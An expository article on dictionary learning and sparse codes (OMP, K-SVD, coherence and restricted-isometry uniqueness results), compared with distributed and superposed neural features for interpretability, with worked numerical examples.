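# Explicit learned dictionaries and distributed neural features: what transparent atoms gain and lose for interpretability

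## Dictionaries, sparse codes and distributed features

Dictionary learning is a family of methods in signal processing and machine learning that describe data as combinations of a few building blocks, called atoms. The full set of atoms is the dictionary. A neural network trained on the same data also forms a description of it, but usually spreads each part of that description over many internal units, each of which serves many parts. The difference matters for interpretability, the study of what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers can inspect an atom directly, but they have to find a property spread over a thousand units before they can study it.

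### Atoms and sparse codes

Take a patch of a grey photograph, 8 pixels by 8. It amounts to 64 brightness values, which form a vector x. Suppose a dictionary holds 256 atoms. Each atom is also a list of 64 values, and therefore a small picture in its own right, typically of a short edge at some position and angle. A patch from the corner of a window frame might then consist of a strong vertical edge, a horizontal edge that meets it, and a faint diagonal where a shadow falls. The other 253 atoms get weight zero. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix D and the weights in a list z, this reads

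x ≈ Dz = 0.9 d₁₂ + 0.7 d₈₈ + 0.2 d₂₀₁

The list z is the sparse code of the patch. Its number of nonzero entries, written ‖z‖₀, is 3 here. The remainder x − Dz contains whatever the three edges do not reproduce, such as texture and camera noise.

This dictionary is overcomplete because it has more atoms (256) than the data have dimensions (64). Sixty-four atoms would be enough to build any patch exactly, provided none of them is a combination of the others. The extra atoms make codes shorter, because a dictionary with atoms for many different edge angles needs fewer of them for any one patch. But they also make the codes ambiguous. If the dictionary had exactly 64 atoms of unit length, all at right angles, each patch would have one exact code, and each atom's weight would be its dot product with the patch. With 256 atoms, infinitely many lists of weights reproduce the same patch, so finding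 a sparse one requires a search. The conditions given so far don't rule out a different trio of atoms that fits just as well. This risk is greater when two atoms are nearly parallel, since either can replace the other. Coherence measures this as the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different atoms in the dictionary.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, traces sparse coding to two communities. Neuroscientists proposed that brains represent information with sparse basis signals. When they broke natural images down this way, the results matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Signal-processing researchers were meanwhile writing signals as sums of a few elements from an overcomplete dictionary. They at first fixed the elements in advance,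 for instance as waves of different frequencies, and later learned them from data. Researchers now apply the same decomposition to the internal activity of trained networks, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that predicts the code in one pass.

### Distributed representations

A neural network consists of successive layers of simple computing elements called units or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for a given input.

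Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways for units to represent entities. A local representation dedicates one unit to each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Hinton and his co-authors conceded that local representations are easier to understand and build, but argued for distributed ones because of how those handle new information.

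In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, without a separate rule. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the connections from the units common to all apes, and the association with onions remains in the connections from the units that distinguish chimpanzees. In a local scheme, learning the fact about chimpanzees would change the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. A new concept is also easier to add in the distributed scheme because it needs only a new stable pattern over the existing units, while a local scheme must find a spare unit that happens to have suitable connections.

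Distributed codes can also be more efficient. When n units record the position of a point in a k-dimensional space and each unit covers its own small zone, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. If the zones are large and overlap, the point activates many units at once, and their combination identifies its position more precisely. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of different patterns that appear as the point moves along a line, and showed that it is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where r is the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. This works only if few points are present at once, because many points together activate so many units that different arrangements become hard to tell apart. The distributed code therefore needs data that are already sparse, whereas dictionary learning imposes sparsity on its codes.

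In these examples a person chose the patterns, but in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) a network learned its own. The data were two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all and 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Each person had their own input unit, so the input made no two people more alike than any others, but the next layer had only six units to encode them. After the network had trained on 100 of the facts, one of the six units separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Hinton had supplied none of these categories. No unit encoded sex, probably because the relationship word ("aunt", "nephew") already fixes the sex of the answer. The network got all four of the held-back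 facts right in one training run and three in another.

A distributed representation can be readable. Hinton's network represents each person as a pattern over six units, and several of those units still have a plain meaning. Hinton made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, so that the weights that stayed large would be the useful ones. Without this shrinkage, the network reached negligible error in 573 passes through the data, but the weights Hinton interpreted came from a run of 1,500 passes with shrinkage.

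### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The activations of a layer with m units form a vector in an m-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the units, for example "unit 3 up, unit 7 up half as much, unit 20 down". Many researchers suppose that networks represent features (recognisable properties of the input) as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ, and features present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produce the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . This is the dictionary equation, with feature directions as atoms and strengths as the code. Barez and colleagues regard the linearity assumption as only a useful approximation, since some features appear to need curved surfaces or several dimensions.

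A single unit also defines a direction, the one in which only that unit varies. When a function like the ReLU acts on each unit separately, it makes the units' axes special, so they are a natural place to look for features. Often, though, a single unit does not correspond to a single feature. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. The definition that Barez and colleagues use also requires that intervening on the neuron's activation changes the behaviour tied to each concept.

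As Elhage and colleagues point out, a code can be fully distributed, with every neuron polysemantic, and still have no more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, the first with direction (1, 1) and the second with direction (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are orthogonal, so a dot product recovers each feature without interference from the other.

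The word "distributed" covers both composition and superposition, which Olah (2023) separates in *Distributed Representations*. An example that Elhage and colleagues borrow from neuroscience shows the difference. Four shapes and four colours combine to make sixteen items. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle". A compositional code uses four shape neurons and four colour neurons, so anything learned about red carries over to every red shape. A binary code needs only four neurons, since four on-off values have sixteen combinations, but if the combinations are arbitrary, no neuron, and perhaps no direction, corresponds to red.

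The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then looks like a slight activation of others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. They used synthetic features to test whether training could produce this arrangement. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstructed them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset for each feature. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones at overlapping angles, which an otherwise identical network without the ReLU never did.

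A small example shows why superposition needs both sparsity and the ReLU. Five features are represented by unit-length directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. An offset of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves 0.69 for the true one, which the network can scale back up. If two features that are not neighbours are present together at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The same offset and ReLU then remove both real features and leave the absent one active. Superposition therefore works well for a network only when such features rarely occur together.

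Elhage and colleagues could establish superposition in toy networks because they knew the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so superposition remains a hypothesis for these models, and researchers dispute how much of polysemanticity it explains.

### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguished three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three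 terms, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

For dictionaries a slightly different division is more useful, because three claims tend to travel together under the one word.

- **The atom can be inspected.** It is an explicit vector that a person can print, plot or compare with others.
- **The code says how much each atom contributed.** Atom j adds exactly zⱼdⱼ, and these amounts sum to the reconstruction Dz.
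- **The whole computation can be followed.** A person can trace how the input led to the output.

A dictionary provides atoms that can be inspected and states how much each contributes to a linear reconstruction, but both are less informative than they sound. An atom learned from image patches can be viewed as a picture, but an atom learned from a language model's activations is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and its meaning has to be inferred from other evidence, such as the texts on which it is active. The contributions are exact only for a given dictionary and code, and they can change if the dictionary changes. Lipton describes the same fragility in ordinary linear models, where the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

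A dictionary does not by itself explain the computation that follows. If the next step is a linear score w·x, each atom's contribution remains separate, because w·Dz is the sum of the terms zⱼ(w·dⱼ). A threshold breaks this separation. If a unit outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two atoms each supply 0.6, the output is 0.2, though either atom alone would produce nothing. The code does not determine how to divide the 0.2 between them, and a deep network contains many such steps. Size also limits transparency. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough dimensions can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and this applies equally to a dictionary with a million atoms. Hinton and colleagues had already warned that when people wire a network by hand with one unit per concept, their feeling of understanding its behaviour "can often be illusory" if that behaviour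 comes from the whole pattern of interacting influences.

### Three yardsticks and adaptivity

Comparing explicit atoms with distributed features requires more than one measure. Readability is how well a person can tell what an atom or unit stands for and how much it contributes to a given case. Mathematical control is what someone can prove about the representation, such as a bound on its error or its identifiability. A representation is identifiable if the data determine its atoms up to order, sign and scale, so that independent fits agree. Lipton's algorithmic transparency falls under mathematical control. Constrained design is the range of properties a designer can impose in advance and then rely on, such as nonnegative weights, at most ten atoms per code, or one atom for each named concept.

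A representation can do well on one of these and badly on another. A fixed set of orthogonal waves gives excellent mathematical control because every patch has one exact code, given by a formula, but a person can learn little about window frames from a wave that spans the whole patch. Hinton's generation unit, by contrast, has an obvious meaning, but no theorem guarantees that a second training run would produce it again.

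All three trade off against adaptivity, which is how freely a representation can adapt to the data and the task. The fixed waves have almost none. A learned dictionary can move its atoms, but it must still rebuild each data point as a weighted sum of a few of them. A deep network can reshape its representation at every layer to suit its training objective. Each restriction that makes a representation easier to read or reason about rules out some candidates, and the best one left cannot fit the training data better than the best of the full set.

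How much worse a restricted representation fits the data depends on the restriction. According to Barez and colleagues, concept bottleneck models, which force a network to predict using only a list of concepts that people named beforehand, lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. A later variant recovers the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but people cannot interpret that information. Sparsity constraints also reduce accuracy, though larger models can recover it. A restriction may even help on new data, because a less flexible representation is less able to fit noise.

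## Learning a dictionary and reading its atoms

Suppose someone cuts 10,000 patches, each 8 pixels by 8, from a set of photographs and wants 256 atoms to describe them. The patches form the columns of a matrix X, and their codes, still unknown, form the columns of a matrix Z. The task is to find the D and Z that

minimize ‖X − DZ‖² subject to ‖zᵢ‖₀ ≤ T for every patch i

where ‖X − DZ‖² adds up the squared errors over every pixel of every patch, and T is the number of atoms that each code may use. A common alternative drops the limit T and puts a price on the size of the weights. It minimizes ½‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁, where ‖Z‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values and λ is the price. This version also needs a cap on the length of the atoms, usually 1. Without it, doubling an atom and halving its weights would leave the reconstruction unchanged at a lower price, so the atoms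 would keep growing.

No formula gives D and Z together, but each is much easier to improve while the other stays fixed, so most methods alternate between the two. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) describes this scheme as a generalization of K-means, the standard method for clustering data. K-means assigns each data point to its nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. It is the special case of dictionary learning in which every code has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1.

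### Finding the codes

When the dictionary is fixed, each patch is a separate problem. Trying every combination of atoms is impractical because 256 atoms form about 2.8 million trios and about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets of ten. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time, so practical methods approximate the solution.

Matching pursuit is a greedy approximation. It picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the patch, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After each pick, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also recomputes the weights of all the atoms chosen so far, so that together they fit the patch as closely as possible. It stops after T atoms, or once the error is small enough.

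A greedy choice can be wrong. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the atoms a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the signal is a + b = (1, 1, 0). The signal's dot product is 1 with a and with b, but 1.2 with c, so OMP picks c first. If limited to two atoms, it then adds a or b and leaves 22% of the signal's squared length unexplained, although a and b together would have reproduced the signal exactly. This happens because c overlaps with both correct atoms. According to Aharon and colleagues, the common approximate methods recover the right code if it is sparse enough, and how sparse it must be depends on the dictionary's properties.

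With the ℓ1 penalty, a standard solver instead repeats two steps. It changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount, setting to zero any that would cross it. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, but it also shrinks the others. The window-frame patch had weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If its three atoms were at right angles, λ = 0.1 would change these to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. At λ = 0.25 they would be 0.65, 0.45 and 0, and the faint shadow would vanish from the description. Anyone who reads the weights in an ℓ1 code as the atoms' contributions will therefore slightly underestimate them.

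This shrinkage also affects the atoms. In *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, Tolooshams and Ba (2021) analysed data generated from a known dictionary. With a fixed λ, they could guarantee only that learning ends near the true atoms, at a distance that depends on λ. When λ decreased over the course of each coding step, the bias disappeared and their method recovered the dictionary.

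### Updating the atoms with K-SVD

Once the codes are known, the simplest update moves every atom a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The method of optimal directions (MOD) of Engan and colleagues jumps straight to the best dictionary for the current codes, D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹. Both keep the codes frozen while the atoms change. K-SVD instead updates one atom at a time, together with the weights that multiply it. For atom k, it proceeds as follows:

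1. Find the patches whose codes use atom k.
2. From each of these patches, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms. The results are the columns of an error matrix E, which contains everything that atom k has to account for.
3. Find the unit vector d and the list of weights w for which the matrix dwᵀ is closest to E.
4. Make d the new atom k and w its new weights, then go on to the next atom.

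Every column of dwᵀ is a multiple of the same vector d, so step 3 amounts to finding the best rank-one approximation of E. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and the first piece is the closest rank-one matrix to the original. The new atom is therefore the first left singular vector of E, and the new weights are its first right singular vector multiplied by its largest singular value.

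Suppose two signals use an atom, and their error columns are (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both are multiples of (2, 1), which has length √5, so the new atom (2, 1)/√5 fits them exactly with weights √5 and 2√5. If both weights had to be 1, as in K-means, the best vector would be the average, (3, 1.5), which leaves a squared error of 2.5. Usually the columns are not parallel and some error remains. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the best atom is (1, 1)/√2 with a weight of 3/√2 for each signal. This approximates both columns as (1.5, 1.5) and reduces the squared error from 10 to 1.

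Step 1 keeps the codes sparse, because if E included every patch, the decomposition would give almost all of them a nonzero weight on atom k. Restricting E also means that the update never adds an atom to a patch's code, so the coding step has to run again after each pass through the dictionary to update each patch's choice of atoms.

K-SVD updates the atoms one at a time, so each update uses the weights that earlier updates have improved. When Aharon and colleagues updated all the atoms in parallel from the old weights, the results were worse and typically took more than four times as many iterations. If the coding step always found the best code, no step could increase the total error, and K-SVD would settle at a local minimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one may exist. Pursuit methods do not always find the best code, so one safeguard is to keep a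 patch's previous set of atoms whenever the new set fits worse, though Aharon and colleagues never needed it in their experiments.

### Edges from natural images

Ten years before K-SVD, a simpler version of this procedure had produced recognisable atoms. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain how simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex, behave. Each simple cell responds to a small region of the visual field, responds most strongly to edges or bars at a particular angle, and is selective for a particular scale. Earlier attempts to train a system on natural images had not produced a full set of functions with all three properties.

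Olshausen and Field minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on each weight. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results. The data were patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs so that broad variations in brightness would not dominate the error. They started the 192 atoms at random values and adjusted them in small steps over about 400,000 patches. Almost all of the atoms became small, oriented patterns, each at a definite position and scale. Together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales.

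Olshausen and Field could check their atoms against measurements of simple cells. The atoms responded to a band of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and about 2 times for simple cells. They also ran the procedure on artificial images built from known parts: single pixels, striped gratings, and small overlapping wave patterns. It recovered the parts each time, which makes it less likely that the method produces edges regardless of the data.

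These results were good evidence that people can read learned atoms. The objective has no term for edges, but edges are visible when the atoms are plotted, and biologists had found similar patterns in the brain. Olshausen and Field did not find this surprising, because natural images contain localized, oriented structures. Reading an atom here means viewing it as a picture and recognising something that occurs in the data.

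Looking at a picture of an atom is not always enough to interpret it. Olshausen and Field also applied principal components analysis, which finds directions at right angles that capture as much of the variance as possible. Some of the leading components are striped and look as if they represent oriented structure in the scenes. But scrambling the images' phases, which destroys the edges and keeps the overall mix of frequencies, produces components that look the same. The stripes therefore come from the frequency mix, and it would be wrong to interpret them as edge detectors.

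### Recovering a known dictionary

Because nobody knows the correct atoms for photographs, Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD on synthetic data. They generated a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 signals, each a random combination of three atoms. They ran K-SVD for up to 80 iterations, starting from a dictionary of data signals and using OMP with exactly three atoms per signal. They counted an original atom as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some learned atom was above 0.99, which allows an angle of about 8 degrees. They repeated the test 50 times at each of four noise levels and compared K-SVD with MOD and a gradient-based method. K-SVD recovered more atoms than the gradient-based method, though that method came closer with a smaller dictionary and more iterations.

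A companion paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, tests K-SVD in a different setting, with 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 signals that each combine seven atoms. K-SVD recovered between 94% and 100% of the atoms when the signal had at least 100 times the energy of the noise. *Dictionary learning* (2018) reports that K-SVD and a related method usually recover 90% to 100% of the atoms on synthetic data.

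The recovery rate depends heavily on the amount of training data. *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014) used the same dictionary size as the original test, 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, and the same threshold of 0.99. With only 200 training signals, K-SVD recovered fewer than 20% of the atoms. A variant that measures error in absolute values instead of squares recovered 40%.

In these tests, an atom is correct if it matches one of the vectors the experimenter used to generate the data, which are random numbers with no meaning. The tests show that the procedure can find the atoms that generated the data, a precondition for reading atoms as causes. They don't show that photographs are generated this way. When Aharon and colleagues turned to real images, they could measure only how useful the atoms were. They learned 441 atoms from 11,000 patches of face photographs and used them to fill in missing pixels in a new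 face. With half the pixels missing, the typical error (root mean square) was 7.1 grey levels for the learned dictionary and 18.4 for a fixed dictionary of the same size made of step-shaped patterns.

### Choices and signs of failure

K-SVD requires the number of atoms and the sparsity level T in advance. The synthetic tests use the true values of both, but for real data someone has to choose them. Aharon and colleagues used 441 atoms for their face images, to match the size of the fixed dictionaries they compared against, and allowed up to ten atoms per patch. One atom has a clear meaning because they assigned it one. They made it constant across all its pixels and kept it unchanged, so that it accounted for the average brightness of each patch and the other atoms could describe deviations from that average.

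Training error is a poor guide for choosing the number of atoms or T, because raising either can only improve the best achievable fit. With 10,000 patches and 10,000 atoms, each atom can be a copy of one patch. Every code then has a single nonzero weight and the error is zero, but the dictionary doesn't capture what the patches have in common. With T = 64, any 64 independent atoms can reproduce every 8-by-8 patch exactly, so the atoms don't have to resemble anything in the data. Error on patches kept out of training reveals the first problem but not the second, because those 64 atoms fit new patches exactly too.

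The starting dictionary matters because the alternation can stop at a local minimum. People commonly start with random vectors or randomly selected data points. Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Atom Refinement*, note that existing convergence guarantees for standard alternating methods all require a start close to the true dictionary. Their own method finds one atom at a time from a random direction. It selects the signals that correlate most strongly with that direction, averages them to get a new direction, and repeats. They proved that this isolates an atom in three steps with high probability in an idealized case where the atoms are at right angles and every possible combination of s atoms occurs exactly once in the data. Which atom a run finds is random, so finding all of them takes many independent runs. For K atoms, K(ln K + t) runs are enough with probability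 at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, so 426 runs are enough to find 50 atoms with 99% confidence. In their experiments, the method converged just as fast with incomplete data and with atoms that were not at right angles.

Three signs of failure are visible in the finished dictionary and its codes.

- **Unused atoms.** If few or no patches use an atom, it has nothing to learn from. Aharon and colleagues replace such an atom with the patch that the dictionary currently represents worst, scaled to unit length.
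- **Duplicates.** If two atoms are nearly parallel, with an absolute dot product above a chosen threshold, Aharon and colleagues replace one of them in the same way.
- **Copies of single examples.** If only one patch uses an atom, the matrix E has one column, and the K-SVD update makes the atom equal to that column, scaled to unit length. The atom then stores whatever the other atoms failed to explain in that patch, including its noise.

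The remedy for the first two problems can cause the third, because the replacement atom starts as a copy of an example and becomes more general only if other patches begin to use it. Before naming an atom, a reader should therefore count the patches that use it and look at several of them. Even if a dictionary passes these checks, another may fit the data equally well.

### Atoms compared with encoder filters

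People can also plot an ordinary neural network's weights as pictures if it was trained on images. In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) asked whether a dictionary is easier to interpret than these weights. From 1,000 charts, such as line and bar graphs, they learned 128 atoms of 16 by 16 pixels with an ℓ1 penalty, applying each atom at positions four pixels apart. For comparison, they trained a convolutional autoencoder with the same number, size and spacing of filters. This network encodes an image by sliding the filters across it, then reconstructs the image from their outputs.

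The autoencoder's filters showed no recognisable structure until Kim and colleagues added random noise to the training images. Line segments and edges then appeared, but too much noise made training unstable. From each model, they chose one element that looked like a red diagonal line and one that looked like a blue diagonal line, and compared where these were active on a sample chart. The two autoencoder filters responded almost identically, with strong outputs wherever the image had fine detail. The two dictionary atoms were active only in places that closely matched them. For one patch of the chart, the sparse code used 5 of the 128 atoms, while all 128 filters had a nonzero output. Across the whole dataset, the average correlation between the activity of different elements was 29.5 for the dictionary and 420.8 for the autoencoder.

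Much of this difference comes from how each model computes its activity. A filter's output is its dot product with the patch, regardless of the other filters. In the sparse coding method that Kim and colleagues used, an active atom suppresses others in proportion to their similarity to it. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a patch is identical to the first. Used as filters, they output 1 and 0.9, which suggests that both patterns are present. Sparse coding with an ℓ1 penalty of λ = 0.1 gives them coefficients of 0.9 and 0, because the first atom already accounts for almost all of the patch.

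A picture of a filter shows a pattern that makes its output large, but many other patterns may do the same. An atom's picture and weight together give its exact contribution to the reconstruction. Kim and colleagues also interpreted atoms by where they were active. For example, one responded to large or multi-line text and another to empty space. This requires the codes as well as the atoms, and it works better when each atom is rarely active. In a typical chart, about 4% of the elements were active.

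The experiment is weaker evidence about human understanding. A dot product is almost never exactly zero, so a count of 128 active filters was almost certain from the start. A code that is mostly zeros also tends to have low correlations. Kim and colleagues judged the meanings by eye and did not test whether other people could use the atoms to understand or predict anything. The two models also differed in the added noise. The results show that sparse coding made the activity much more selective, and selective activity is easier to attribute to something in the image.

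### Tracing an atom to its training examples

Another way to read an atom is to ask which data it came from. Tolooshams and Ba proved that, under common conditions, every atom is a weighted sum of the training examples, and gave a formula for the weights. Their objective is the ℓ1 version above with an added term (ω/2)‖D‖², which keeps the atoms from growing. Once training has converged, a small change to D no longer reduces the objective, so its derivative with respect to D is zero. This gives

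D(ZZᵀ + ωI) = XZᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Each column of XZᵀ is a sum of training examples, weighted by how strongly they use a given atom. Multiplying by the inverse of the bracket mixes these columns, and the result is still a weighted sum of examples. If wⱼ lists the weights of atom j in all the training codes, the share of example k in atom j is the kth entry of (ZᵀZ + ωI)⁻¹wⱼ.

The two signals from the K-SVD example, (2, 1) and (4, 2), show how this works. Suppose the dictionary has only the atom (2, 1)/√5, the signals have weights √5 and 2√5, and ω is negligible. The squared weights sum to 25, so the first signal's share is √5/25 ≈ 0.09 and the second's is twice that, 2√5/25 ≈ 0.18. Adding 0.09 of the first signal to 0.18 of the second gives the atom, about (0.89, 0.45).

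Tolooshams and Ba applied the formula to atoms learned from handwritten digits 0 to 4 and displayed each atom next to the training images with the largest and smallest shares. For one atom in a shorter paper, *Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning Networks*, the two largest shares were only about 0.06 each. An atom can therefore summarize many images, so a few top examples may describe it incompletely.

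The same algebra expresses the reconstruction of a new image as a weighted sum of training images. For new digits, the most important training images had weights above 1. For small photographs of objects, a kind of image absent from the training data, the largest weights were often half or a tenth as large. Tolooshams and Ba suggest that users can treat such low weights as a sign that the dictionary represents an image badly.

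This reading shows which training images an atom came from, but a person still has to look at those images to interpret the atom. The reading does not depend on sparsity, since the derivation treats Z as given and λ does not appear in the result. The final linear layer of an ordinary autoencoder has the same property if it is trained to minimize squared error with the same penalty on its weights. The shares do not predict the effect of deleting a training image, because the formula holds the codes fixed, and retraining without the image would change the codes as well as the atoms.

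## Checking whether the dictionary and its codes are the only ones that fit

Reading a sparse code as a list of what a data point contains means assuming that no other list would do as well. This can be false even when the dictionary is right, because one point may have several equally short codes. If the dictionary is also unknown, quite different atoms may fit the whole dataset. Because a dictionary is an explicit matrix, we can sometimes prove that neither problem occurs.

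### One point with three codes

Take three atoms in two dimensions: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) has three exact codes with two atoms each:

- 2a + b, with an ℓ1 norm of 3
- a + √2 c, with an ℓ1 norm of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41
- −b + 2√2 c, with an ℓ1 norm of 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83

All three codes have zero error and two nonzero weights, so neither accuracy nor sparsity favours any of them. The ℓ1 penalty selects a + √2 c because that code has the smallest ℓ1 norm, but this doesn't show that the code is correct. If the point was actually generated as 2a + b, the selected code omits b and includes c, which played no part. Requiring nonnegative weights would rule out −b + 2√2 c but leave the other two.

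### The coherence rule

The atom c causes the problem because it overlaps with both a and b. For unit-length atoms, the coherence μ is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms, which here is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. A low enough coherence guarantees that short codes are unique.

Suppose two different codes z and z′ reproduce the same point exactly. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the q atoms with nonzero weights in z − z′ cancel one another out. Let v be the weight with the largest absolute value. The dot product of the weighted sum with that weight's atom must also be zero. That atom contributes v, and each of the other q − 1 atoms contributes at most μ|v| in absolute value. The others can cancel v only if (q − 1)μ ≥ 1, which means q ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

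The two codes must therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero weights in total. If one has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ), the other has more, so the short code is the unique sparsest one. For the three atoms above, ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 1.2, so the rule covers points that need only one atom, such as (3, 0) = 3a, but not (2, 1).

### Restricted isometry and noise

Coherence looks at atoms two at a time, while a code may use dozens. The restricted isometry property deals with larger sets directly. A dictionary has this property at level δ for q atoms if

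(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most q nonzero weights, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The smallest δ that works is δ_q. When it is small, every set of q atoms behaves almost as if its members were at right angles. If s is the number of atoms in a code, the difference between two such codes has at most 2s nonzero weights. When δ₂ₛ is below 1, that difference cannot vanish under D, so the two codes cannot describe the same point. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, use a standard bound that gives δ₂ₛ ≤ (2s − 1)μ. The right-hand side is below 1 exactly when s < ½(1 + 1/μ), so the coherence rule is a cheap sufficient test for this property.

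Uniqueness itself is much harder to check. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has 8.4 million pairs, and a computer can check them all quickly. To confirm that codes with 40 atoms are unique, it would have to examine every set of 80 atoms, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of those. A cleverer search is unlikely to solve the problem in general because, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, deciding whether two different s-atom codes can produce the same signal is NP-hard.

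Real data also contain noise, so a code only has to reproduce a point approximately. Suppose two s-atom codes both reproduce a point to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the restricted isometry property limits the distance between the codes to 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₛ). This limit is 2.8ε at δ₂ₛ = 0.5 but rises to 20ε at δ₂ₛ = 0.99, where uniqueness has little practical value.

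This bound compares codes but doesn't provide a way to find one. In *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, Papyan, Romano and colleagues give a guarantee for basis pursuit, which chooses the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those within ε of the data. If the true code uses s < ¼(1 + 1/μ) atoms, the squared distance between it and the result is at most 4ε²/(1 − μ(4s − 1)). This limit on s is half the earlier one. The result may still contain the wrong atoms, because basis pursuit can replace a true atom with a false one if their weights are small enough to keep the error within the bound. The guarantee holds even for worst-case noise, and Papyan and colleagues note that much stronger results are possible when the noise is random.

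### A dictionary of realistic size

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have arbitrarily low coherence. For K atoms in m dimensions, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √((K − m)/(m(K − 1)))

The bound follows from the K by K table of dot products between all pairs of atoms. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to K. The table's eigenvalues also sum to K, and at most m of them are nonzero because the atoms have only m dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore sum to at least K²/m, and this sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the table. The diagonal contributes K, so the other K(K − 1) entries have an average squared overlap of at least (K − m)/(m(K − 1)). The largest squared overlap must be at least this average.

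For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the bound gives μ ≥ 0.0325. The uniqueness rule then covers at most 15 atoms per code, and the noise guarantee at most 7. Even with 7, the error in the code can be 5.7 times the noise. These figures assume the best possible dictionary. Among 4,096 random directions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.19, so the uniqueness rule covers only three atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses dictionaries of this size, with 40 active atoms, for the activations of a language model and a vision model.

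These codes can be unique even without a coherence guarantee. Garfinkle and Hillar show that, when there is no noise, almost every dictionary with at least 2s dimensions has unique s-atom codes. "Almost every" means that a dictionary with entries drawn from a continuous distribution fails with probability zero. With 768 dimensions, the result covers codes of up to 384 atoms. It does not cover the three-atom example, which has only two dimensions, because it requires at least four for two-atom codes.

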